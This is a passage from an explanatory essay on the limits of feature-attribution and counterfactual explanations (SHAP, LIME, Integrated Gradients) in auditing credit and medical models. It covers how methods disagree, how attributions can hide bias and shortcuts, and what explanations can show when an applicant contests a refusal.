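A lender's penalties don't follow this formula, but it has a similar reason to leave an embarrassing feature out of its letters if auditors test only the features mentioned there. Suppose an auditor can run 5,000 checks on the lender's 20 features and reserves 10% of them to divide equally among the features. A feature that the letters never mention gets 25 checks. If changing it alters 1.86% of decisions, as employment did in the German Credit experiment, the auditor has a 63% chance of missing the effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving more of the reserve to factors that are especially important or that past reports have understated. If the auditor split 480 of the 500 reserved checks equally between two legally protected features, the chance of missing an effect of that size in either one would fall to about 1%, and the other 18 features could still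 get at least one check each.

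## Why honest explanations of one decision can differ

A lender may honestly leave a feature out of its letters even though another explanation method, or other settings, might have ranked it near the top. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that can change an explanation while the decision stays the same: the method, its settings, the exact shape of the model, and the reference dataset. A provider can often defend its choices, and the explanation can be a correct report of what the method computes. Bordt and colleagues compare this to clustering, where an analyst sorts data into groups without knowing any true labels. The analyst can rule out a silly grouping but can't show which of two sensible groupings is correct.

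### The method

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction about one person in a US census dataset. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to age, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked capital gains first. In 2025, Rawal and colleagues found a sharper conflict when they explained why a neural network had classified one patient as diabetic. The patient's body mass index counted against that classification according to SHAP but towards it according to Integrated Gradients.

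For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in 2022, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They also compared six methods, using enough samples for each method's output to settle, so chance can't explain much of the disagreement they found. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. The methods disagreed even more on German Credit, possibly because it has 20 features.

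They then showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. People often chose a method because of its theory or publication date, or because its answer matched their intuition. The paper's best-known figure, that 86% of respondents had no principled way to resolve disagreements, comes from only 14 people. The 86% consists of seven who had personal rules of thumb and five who had no method. The other two used some measure of fidelity.

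Practice does not seem to have improved much since. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who named 16 techniques for feature attribution alone. Eighteen had chosen their method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, and 16 partly because it was popular. Only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. The sample is small, but it suggests that a lender might have chosen its explanation method because the software was easy to use.

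### The settings

LIME needs a definition of "nearby" before it can fit its formula. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation this definition should control. Nine of their 34 respondents said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters.

SHAP has a less visible setting that controls how it fills in the features it treats as absent. The version described so far draws their values from the reference dataset, ignoring the features it keeps. Another version draws only values that are plausible given the features it keeps. Suppose a model's score is income in thousands of pounds, and every applicant's savings are exactly a tenth of their income. The average income is £50,000 and the applicant earns £30,000. The usual version attributes −20 to income and 0 to savings, because the model ignores savings.

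In the other version, knowing her savings is enough to work out her income. Whichever feature SHAP reveals first lowers the expected score from 50 to 30, and the second doesn't change it. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature −10. An auditor who wants to know what the model uses should prefer the first answer, while one who wants to know which facts about her predict a low score might prefer the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two versions generally agree only when the features are independent, which is rarely true of credit data.

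Even the way a provider records a feature can change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the researchers kept the classifier fixed but replaced exact ages with age bands. In each of six conditions, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% kept the same class and had a large change in their SHAP values. The researchers prove that banding amounts to explaining a slightly altered person against a slightly altered reference dataset. SHAP values based on exact ages and on age bands therefore measure different things, though a recipient would probably not notice.

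Counterfactual explanations can differ even more. If the applicant on the scorecard changes only her income and debts, in whole thousands, nine combinations are just enough to get her the loan, from £10,000 more income to £8,000 less debt. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit dataset. They counted every changed case that was close enough to the original, whereas a lender that always reports the closest case would usually have only one counterfactual for each way of measuring distance.

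A dishonest lender can use this freedom to hide discrimination. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a bank that tells a woman she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. The bank deliberately leaves out that she would also have been approved as a man. The bank's explanation is true, and resubmitting her file with the suggested changes would confirm it.

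### The exact shape of the model

Two models can make nearly the same decisions for different reasons. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest to predict whether patients' diabetes would progress. The models were right 71% and 74% of the time and agreed on 94% of predictions. Even when the models agreed about a patient, their SHAP explanations could look quite different.

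For a typical person in German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient boosted tree (a model built from many small decision trees) also worked for logistic regression. An applicant who follows a lender's advice could therefore be refused again if the lender has since replaced its model.

Bordt and colleagues compared two linear models on breast cancer data. One had an accuracy of 96%, and the other, trained on random labels, had an accuracy of 36%. They found the two models' SHAP charts hard to tell apart. Some resemblance is expected, because both models' attributions depend partly on how far the patient is from the average. They also compared the charts by eye, so a numerical test might have separated the models. Still, a reader who gets only a chart is unlikely to notice that the model has learned nothing useful.

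*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured the effect of the model on a larger scale, with five models and 24 datasets. It compared the SHAP rankings for every pair of models, using only cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom both XGBoost and logistic regression rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions under XGBoost and age under logistic regression.

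The study attributes the gap to the type of model, but its evidence for this is weaker than it looks. It used one program to compute SHAP values for the trees and another for logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the software. When the study replaced SHAP with LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, which Thackshanaramana attributes to LIME's use of linear formulas. In a controlled test, XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had identical rankings, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so a new seed probably produced the same model.

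Correlated features give a theoretical reason to expect such reversals. Suppose a model uses this year's income and ignores last year's. If the two are interchangeable in the population, a model that uses last year's instead is exactly as accurate, but the attributions for the two features are swapped. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that training with a random element can produce models that rank correlated features in either order. The exceptions are uncorrelated features, training that always produces the same model, and training with a built-in preference for one feature.

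Requiring higher accuracy may not make models' explanations agree more. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared, mostly on images, models that were all close to the best accuracy and predicted the same class for the same case. Their explanations disagreed about as much under a strict accuracy threshold as under a loose one.

In all these cases, each explanation can be faithful to its own model. The lender runs only one of them, so its letter can be true even if an equally good model would have led to another letter. (Equally good models can also reach different decisions, which may give an applicant grounds for appeal.)

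### The reference dataset

Suppose another lender adds income to twice savings, both in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £10,000 scores 50. The lender could compare her with either of two groups, or with a mixture:

| Reference group | Average income | Average savings | Average score | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
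| Group A | £50,000 | £10,000 | 70 | −20 | 0 |
| Group B | £30,000 | £20,000 | 70 | 0 | −20 |
| Equal mixture | £40,000 | £15,000 | 70 | −10 | −10 |

The applicant's low income explains the whole shortfall when she is compared with group A, and her low savings explain it when she is compared with group B. The lender could produce any split in between by varying the mixture of the two groups.

The usual consistency checks don't distinguish between these explanations. Every row adds up to −20, as it should, and passes a repeat-run check. The removal check doesn't help if the auditor uses the lender's own reference group, because replacing her income with group A's average raises her score to 70, and so does replacing her savings with group B's average. An auditor needs to know who is in the reference group and can't learn that from SHAP values alone.

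Bordt and colleagues built a similar example with two population groups. Almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other when they compared a member of one group with everybody instead of with that group alone. Data about people unlike the applicant can also shift the attributions. In *VARSHAP* (2025), changing the data in a distant region turned one of the SHAP values for an unchanged case from positive to negative, while LIME's values stayed more consistent.

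*RelShap* (2026) treats the problem as less serious. It holds that the choice between the training data and the full dataset barely matters if the two have similar distributions, and that problems arise when the reference data is heavily skewed. This is consistent with the example, since groups A and B are very different populations. But a lender can have a good reason to use a skewed group. For instance, it might compare refused applicants with approved ones because the refused applicants want to know what the approved ones had that they lacked.

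A small random sample of reference cases can also change an explanation, even if it comes from the right population. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, drew 100 reference cases at random, explained a fixed model's predictions, and repeated this five times. In one German Credit example, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration in one run, but savings, the current account and credit history in another. On a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs for one type of neural network. For the same type of network on German Credit, the usual top feature ranked first about 96% of the time, so the first example was not typical.

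A provider can make SHAP results more repeatable by using K-means to condense the reference data into a few representative profiles, so an auditor who scored only repeatability would prefer K-means. But this changes what SHAP measures. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features with those from the full reference data. The difference exceeded their benchmark for 89% of the K-means explanations and 6% of those from random samples.

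### Whether agreement between methods is evidence

Explanation methods can disagree widely, but when they do agree, *XALIGN* (2026) treats the agreement as a practical sign of robustness. On German Credit, for example, two versions of SHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for features such as the loan's duration and amount.

But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are different ways to calculate Shapley values, so their agreement mostly shows that the software works. If both used group A in the example above, both would attribute the decision to income, and a third SHAP program would add no new evidence. LIME doesn't compare the applicant with a reference group in this way, so its agreement is better evidence, though it also relies on altered files that may not resemble any real applicant.

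A provider can also deliberately make explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposed in 2023 to train models so that these methods disagree less about them. This could be a reasonable goal, since such a model may be easier to explain. But if a lender has trained its model this way, the methods agree partly because of the training, and an auditor should give their agreement less weight. It would be better for the auditor to pick a second method whose assumptions differ on the point in dispute, without telling the lender in advance.

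### Fixing the question and the settings in advance

Much of this disagreement is only apparent, because the methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two attributions is correct usually makes no sense until someone has specified what each should measure. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. Bordt and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that the methods measure different things, and say this is their point, because the provider can choose among them.

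The 2022 measurements on COMPAS partly support the reply. Among the gradient-based methods, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure how steeply the output changes with each feature, agreed strongly with each other. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which measure something closer to each feature's contribution, also agreed strongly. The strong disagreements were between methods from different pairs, so the choice of method mattered much less when the methods measured the same kind of quantity.

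A supervisor could therefore specify the question that every explanation must answer. A rule might require standard SHAP values, with exact ages and a reference sample that the supervisor draws from all of last year's applicants. Each model and applicant would then have only one correct set of values. The lender in the example could no longer switch from group A to group B when a customer complains about income. A rule for counterfactuals would need to set a distance measure and list the features that may change.

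Fixing the reference sample would help some lenders more than others. Hwang and colleagues compared the effect of redrawing the sample with the effect of retraining the same type of model. On two datasets of about 45,000 records each, redrawing the sample changed the explanations more. Retraining generally had the larger effect on German Credit and a diabetes dataset, which have fewer than 1,000 records each. A fixed sample would remove the larger source of variation for a big lender, but often only the smaller one for a lender with little data. The sample would also need to be large, which takes a lot of computation. Explaining 9,000 cases against just 100 reference cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

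Rules about explanations can't dictate which model a lender builds, so a lender that knows the explanation settings in advance can train several equally accurate models and deploy the one with the least embarrassing explanations. A supervisor could check how much the explanation depends on that choice. Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlations between explanations from several models that make the same prediction. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the study's own data and might not suit a particular lender. The lender would also have to include models it had no part in selecting, because otherwise it could submit several whose explanations agree.

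Even when everyone uses the same settings, recipients may misread an explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who is told to raise her account balance to $14,000. She would naturally assume that $15,000 is also enough, but with a complicated model it may not be. The paper proposes attaching a card that gives an interpretation valid for that model. An auditor with query access could test the interpretation by submitting higher balances.

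Bordt and colleagues think an auditor who can query the model should ignore the explanations. They would also object that there is no objective reason to prefer one group of settings, but a convention doesn't need one. Accountants have no uniquely true way to spread the cost of a machine over its life, yet a company that must keep to one method can't change it whenever profits fall. The convention still has to be a good one. If a supervisor told lenders to compare each applicant only with people on the same income, every lender could comply honestly, and no applicant would learn that her income had counted against her.

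## What attributions reveal about bias and shortcuts

Auditors usually want to know whether a model disadvantages a group or relies on a shortcut, a pattern in the training data that predicts the right answer for the wrong reason. Attributions can fail to reveal either problem, even when a supervisor has settled the method and the reference dataset and a lender calculates its SHAP values exactly.

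### A model that never sees the applicant's sex

A hypothetical lender uses a model that approves everyone in one occupation and refuses everyone else. Among its applicants, 70% of men and 30% of women have that occupation. The lender approves women at 0.43 times the rate of men, far below the 0.8 threshold of the 80 percent rule. Sex is not an input to the model, so its attribution is zero.

If half the applicants are women, the lender approves half of all applicants. Occupation gets an attribution of −0.5 for each refused applicant and +0.5 for each approved one, whatever their sex. These values are correct and the same on every run, but they do not reveal the problem. Changing the sex recorded on a file would not reveal it either.

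An auditor who knows which applicants are women can average the attributions within each group. For occupation, the women's average is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.2 and the men's is +0.2. The difference of 0.4 equals the gap in approval rates, because SHAP values add up to the output. The auditor could have found that gap from the decisions alone, but in a model with 20 features, the same averages would divide it among the features and help the auditor choose which ones to investigate. This works less well when the features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of all the features can then be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models.

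The other version of SHAP, which fills in only plausible values, does reflect the proxy. If the auditor adds sex as an input that the model does not use, a refused woman gets −0.1 for sex and −0.4 for occupation, while a refused man gets +0.1 and −0.6. The nonzero values for sex are a useful hint of the proxy, but an auditor could easily mistake them for proof that the model uses sex directly.

Neither version shows whether the occupation is a good reason to lend. The auditor would need repayment records to find out.

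### When an attribution is no better than a guess

People often read a negative attribution for income as advice to earn more. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can be a mistake even when the attribution is exact. Their result covers every method with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. Second, if the model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's own effect.

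The applicant on the scorecard earns £30,000. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose everyone in the reference dataset earns £40,000. Here are four ways a model could turn income into points:

| How points change with income | At £30,000 | At £35,000 | At £40,000 | Attribution | Effect of £5,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise steadily (the scorecard) | 90 | 105 | 120 | −30 | +15 |
| Fall, then rise | 90 | 75 | 120 | −30 | −15 |
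| Stay flat, then rise | 90 | 90 | 120 | −30 | 0 |
| Rise, then fall | 90 | 105 | 90 | 0 | +15 |

The first three models give the applicant the same attribution, but a small raise would help her under one, hurt her under another and make no difference under the third. Under the fourth, a raise would help even though income has an attribution of zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is possible for any attribution and any behaviour near the case, under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, and the reference data must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any way inside that range and to bend outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

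The conclusion concerns a user who must decide between two possible behaviours, such as "a raise helps" and "a raise hurts", from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting that a raise hurts when it does. Specificity is the chance of correctly concluding that it helps when it does. Taking the worst case among the models of each kind, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

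Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin will, on average, catch half of the harmful cases and clear half of the helpful ones, which already reaches this limit. A user who wants to catch at least 90% of the harmful cases under every model can't be sure of clearing more than 10% of the helpful ones.

This is a worst-case result, and an auditor who knows more about the model can do better. If the lender guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score, the second and fourth models are impossible. The auditor still can't tell the first from the third, so they don't know whether £5,000 would help.

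The problem also occurs outside contrived models. In their 2022 experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, probably because both questions were about the model's behaviour near the case. On the three image datasets, every method performed about as well as guessing.

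The alternative they propose is to query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change by more than L for each unit of a feature. The auditor submits n random values within a distance δ of the original value and checks whether the output moves. If the feature can move the output by at least ε in that range, the chance of noticing is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, a 5% range and an output change of 1%, the formula gives a 92% chance after five queries. The cost rises steeply if the auditor wants to vary several features together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance. Even that compares well with their SHAP estimates for tabular data, which combined 100 reference cases with 500 samples of feature sets and so probably needed about 50,000 outputs per case.

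The guarantee requires a numerical score that changes gradually. If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", the answer can flip at a single threshold, so the auditor can't bound how fast it changes.

### What a small average SHAP value shows

An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses postcode at all might average the magnitude of postcode's SHAP values over thousands of applicants. Scientists often use such averages to decide which features to discard. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved that a model may still need a feature whose average is small, or even exactly zero.

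Their example is a ring-shaped population, with model outputs they found by computer. A smaller example shows the same thing. A lender records each applicant's postcode district and city. Districts A and B are in the northern city, C and D are in the southern city, and each district has the same number of applicants. The pass mark is 600.

| District | City | Real applicants? | Score | SHAP value for district | SHAP value for city |
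|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | Yes | 590 | 0 | −10 |
| B | North | Yes | 610 | 0 | +10 |
| C | South | Yes | 590 | 0 | −10 |
| D | South | Yes | 610 | 0 | +10 |
| A | South | No | 630 | +20 | +10 |
| B | South | No | 570 | −20 | −10 |
| C | North | No | 630 | +20 | +10 |
| D | North | No | 570 | −20 | −10 |

The lender refuses everyone in A and C and approves everyone in B and D, so the district alone determines every real decision. Yet the SHAP value for district is zero for every real applicant. The city gets all the attribution, although it adds no information once the district is known.

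This happens because SHAP combines real values into files that could not exist. For an applicant from district A, revealing the district first raises the average score from 600 to 610, since half of the mixed files put district A in the south, where it would score 630. Revealing the district after the city lowers the average from 600 to 590, so the two changes cancel when SHAP averages them.

A lender could build such a model deliberately. A similar model might also arise by accident, because the training data include nobody from district A in the southern city and so do little to determine the score such a person would get.

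As a simple fix, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest shuffling each column separately before calculating the SHAP values. In the example, half of the shuffled files are impossible combinations, for which district has a SHAP value of +20 or −20. The average size of district's SHAP value therefore rises from 0 to 10 points, and the auditor can see that the model uses district.

A feature's SHAP value is provably zero for every combination of feature values that shuffling can produce if and only if the model ignores the feature for all those combinations. Suppose instead that the feature's average absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is at most ε, and that the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1. Then some model that doesn't use the feature has a mean squared difference from the original's outputs of less than d²ε. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for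 KernelSHAP, the most popular way to estimate SHAP values, even if its estimates are far from the true values.

The guarantee is weak for a model with many features. With 20 features, d² is 400, so an auditor who wants a mean squared difference below 0.01 needs an average SHAP value of at most 0.000025. The bound gives no information above 0.000625, because a model that always outputs 0.5 would also satisfy it. The bound also averages over shuffled files, and real applicants may resemble only a small share of those. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say better methods exist for eliminating features. Their result makes a common practice safer, but an auditor who can query the model could test the district directly.

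Even a perfect result would show only that the model doesn't use the feature. A lender that approves applicants from only one occupation would pass this check for sex, even if almost everyone in that occupation were a man.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody has suspected

Shortcuts are easier to study in images because researchers can add them deliberately. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked every image of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. In healthy networks, adding the mark moved fewer than 10%.

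They then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the mark. For the tag and the plain gradient method, the average similarity, where 1 means identical, was as follows:

| Task | Faulty network, which relies on the tag | Healthy network, which ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they did so nearly as much when the network did not. For dog breeds, they highlighted the tag slightly more for the healthy network than for the faulty one. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights, had the highest scores for faulty networks and, in most cases, for healthy ones too. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

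An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On hand X-rays without a tag, the faulty and healthy networks' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. But on their own scale, a score below 0.4 means weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The bigger problem is that the engineer has only one network and nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about detecting unknown shortcuts with some explanation methods, but it also relies on comparing networks with and without the shortcut.

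Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. The median rating of a faulty network was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so explanations made people more cautious without leading them to reject the network. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 for one method, TCAV, and stayed at 3 for the other two. TCAV measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction, so it suits someone who already has a suspicion to test.

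### Clinicians shown a biased model

An attribution can identify a problem without helping the person reading it. In a randomised study from 2022 and 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first worked without AI, then saw predictions from a standard model and a biased one. Half of them also saw heatmaps of the image areas behind each prediction.

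The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that researchers trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. It gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
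|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but even 7.2 points would make up less than two-thirds of the loss. The clinicians were diagnosing patients rather than auditing the model. An auditor who looked at a hundred of these heatmaps in a row would be much more likely to notice that they kept highlighting bone.

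*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports newer experiments in which 818 non-experts were asked about bias directly. Showing people explicit attribution values improved their detection of bias with an effect size of 0.22, meaning that a random person who saw the values would do better than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time. Participants who understood a biased model better also tended to trust it less, as an auditor would hope.

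The way an explanation is presented can also benefit the model's provider. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment with three levels of "trust junk", material that makes an explanation more persuasive without justifying more trust. As the title indicates, trust junk led participants to support models that discriminated heavily. A lender that designs its own explanations could use the same effect.

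Evidence from medicine on whether explanations help clinicians is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

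Researchers still seldom run such tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024, and only 11% included a user study. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 15 checked explanations against expert knowledge. That check can expose a shortcut that looks absurd, but not one that looks sensible, such as a credit model's reliance on occupation.

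### X-ray shortcuts that further tests confirmed

Attributions have helped to find real faults. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that AI could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The models' AUC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, where 0.5 is chance.

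The training data made shortcuts easy to learn. In one dataset, the negative images all came from a single American hospital, while the positive ones came from scientific publications and websites, so any feature that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease.

Saliency maps suggested what the models had learned. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. This network often added or removed the same letters.

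DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays to test the hypothesis that the models relied on side markers and the patient's position. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image changed the prediction significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. In one example, giving a positive image the marker from a negative image lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, though the model would still have called the image positive. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image raised the predicted odds, which confirmed that the models used the patient's position.

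Almost any edit changes a network's output a little, so without the comparison with random patches, the researchers could not have distinguished a shortcut from ordinary sensitivity to damaged images.

Attributions also exposed a shortcut that testing at another hospital could not. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy elsewhere. An auditor who looked only at external accuracy would have credited the model with medical knowledge it didn't have. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explanation methods, and their study is good evidence for this, provided someone follows up on the explanations with experiments.

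A suspicious saliency map is hard to interpret without a follow-up check. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, one type of saliency map consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas. A more detailed type also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which the researchers describe as possible shortcuts. A model could be using the tubes as a sign that a patient is seriously ill, or the map could be highlighting them because they stand out in the image.

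An auditor can sometimes detect a shortcut without an attribution map or any other explanation of the model's predictions. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model may learn to recognise the drain instead of the condition. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested for this on two large X-ray datasets by leaving out the images with drains, and the models' performance fell. The test did require someone who knew about drains.

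Radiologists can spot a suspicious attribution more easily than credit auditors can. They know that evidence of pneumonia should be in the lungs, so an attribution map that highlights a shoulder is immediately suspicious. Credit auditors can't rule out features this way, because occupation, postcode and time in a job can each be a legitimate reason for a decision or a proxy for a protected characteristic.

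### What an attribution can settle

A non-zero SHAP value for sex proves that the model uses sex somewhere, provided the value is exact and comes from the standard version, because a model that ignores sex for every possible file always gets a value of zero. The model may use sex only for files that no real applicant would send, as with the city in the postcode example. The auditor needs exact values because sampling error can produce a small non-zero number. The auditor must also check that the values don't come from the version that fills in plausible values, since it gives sex a non-zero value even when the model ignores it.

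An attribution of zero proves much less than a nonzero one. It shows that the model ignores a feature only if the attribution is zero for the shuffled combinations of feature values as well as for real applicants, and the feature may still influence decisions through a proxy. To find out whether women fare worse, the auditor has to compare decisions by sex, and the lender may not have the data to do this. An auditor can test whether more income would help a particular applicant with a few queries to the model. Testing whether a hospital's model relies on a marker in its images requires edited images and a control.

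Attributions are most useful for choosing among these tests when there are too many to run. An image has thousands of regions that could contain a shortcut, and DeGrave and colleagues could not have edited them all. If a credit model has 20 features, an auditor can often test every one, including those with an attribution of zero.

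## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

A refused loan applicant can use an explanation for recourse, to do better next time, or for contestation, to get the lender to withdraw or correct the refusal. Huang and Grote point out that these uses require different information. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the refusal and needs to know about features she can change, such as her savings. If she contests the refusal, she suspects a mistake, and the features that matter most to her are often ones she can't change, such as her age or race. A single counterfactual explanation will rarely serve both purposes.

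Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations are weak grounds for contesting a decision, even when the applicant's common sense about lending is right.

### What "wrong" can mean

They compare the lender's actual decision with the normatively correct one and the epistemically correct one. The normatively correct decision depends on whether the applicant would in fact repay, and the epistemically correct decision depends on her true probability of repaying, p(x), where x is her true features. The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ, the lender's threshold. The lender actually approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

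The normatively correct decision can differ from the epistemically correct one even when no one has made a mistake. If the threshold for approving a loan is an 80% chance of repayment, and each borrower in a group has a 90% chance, the lender is right to approve them all, even though about one in ten will default.

A challenge can then succeed at four levels, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the refused applicant has shown |
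|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true probability of repayment is above the threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision on some file close to hers |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimated probability is off for some file close to hers |

Only the top two levels concern her own case. The lowest gives her almost no grounds for complaint, because nearly every model's estimates are slightly wrong for some cases.

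### Why common sense and an explanation prove only a nearby error

People often judge an explanation by a rule of thumb, such as continuity, which holds that people with nearly identical files should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation can show that a model breaks this rule by describing a file very close to a refused applicant's that the model would approve. If the rule applies, exactly one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. The rule also has exceptions, since a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old with the same finances.

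Another rule of thumb, a reasons rule, is that certain facts are reason enough to approve someone. An anchor can conflict with such a rule if the model refuses nearly everyone in the anchor's region and those facts are true of some people there. In an example from the German Credit data, the anchor covered 83 people, all of whom the model rated as bad risks. A reasons rule for approval covered 29 people, ten of whom the anchor also covered. If the reasons rule is right, the model misjudged those ten, but this doesn't help an applicant whom only the anchor covers. If an applicant meets the reasons rule and it has no exceptions, her refusal is wrong, but she could work that out from the rule and the refusal, without the anchor.

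### A larger loan that improves the odds

A third rule of thumb, monotonicity, is that increasing one feature should always push the decision in the same direction. For example, a larger loan should be no easier to get, all else being equal. In the German Credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 by a decision tree. LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight of 0.0614, which suggests that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances.

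LIME's formula is only an approximation, so the model might not really favour larger loans. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model's probabilities must be wrong somewhere nearby if larger loans never improve the true odds, the features vary independently in LIME's sample, and

LIME's mean squared error < w² × Var(loan amount)

where w is LIME's weight for the amount and the variance is across the altered copies. If the model followed the true odds, its output would never rise with the amount. The closest such output to LIME's rising line is a flat one, which already misses the line by w² × Var on average. A smaller error therefore rules this out. The paper does not report the error for this applicant. A fully grown tree normally jumps between 0 and 1, which a linear formula fits badly, so the condition may not hold.

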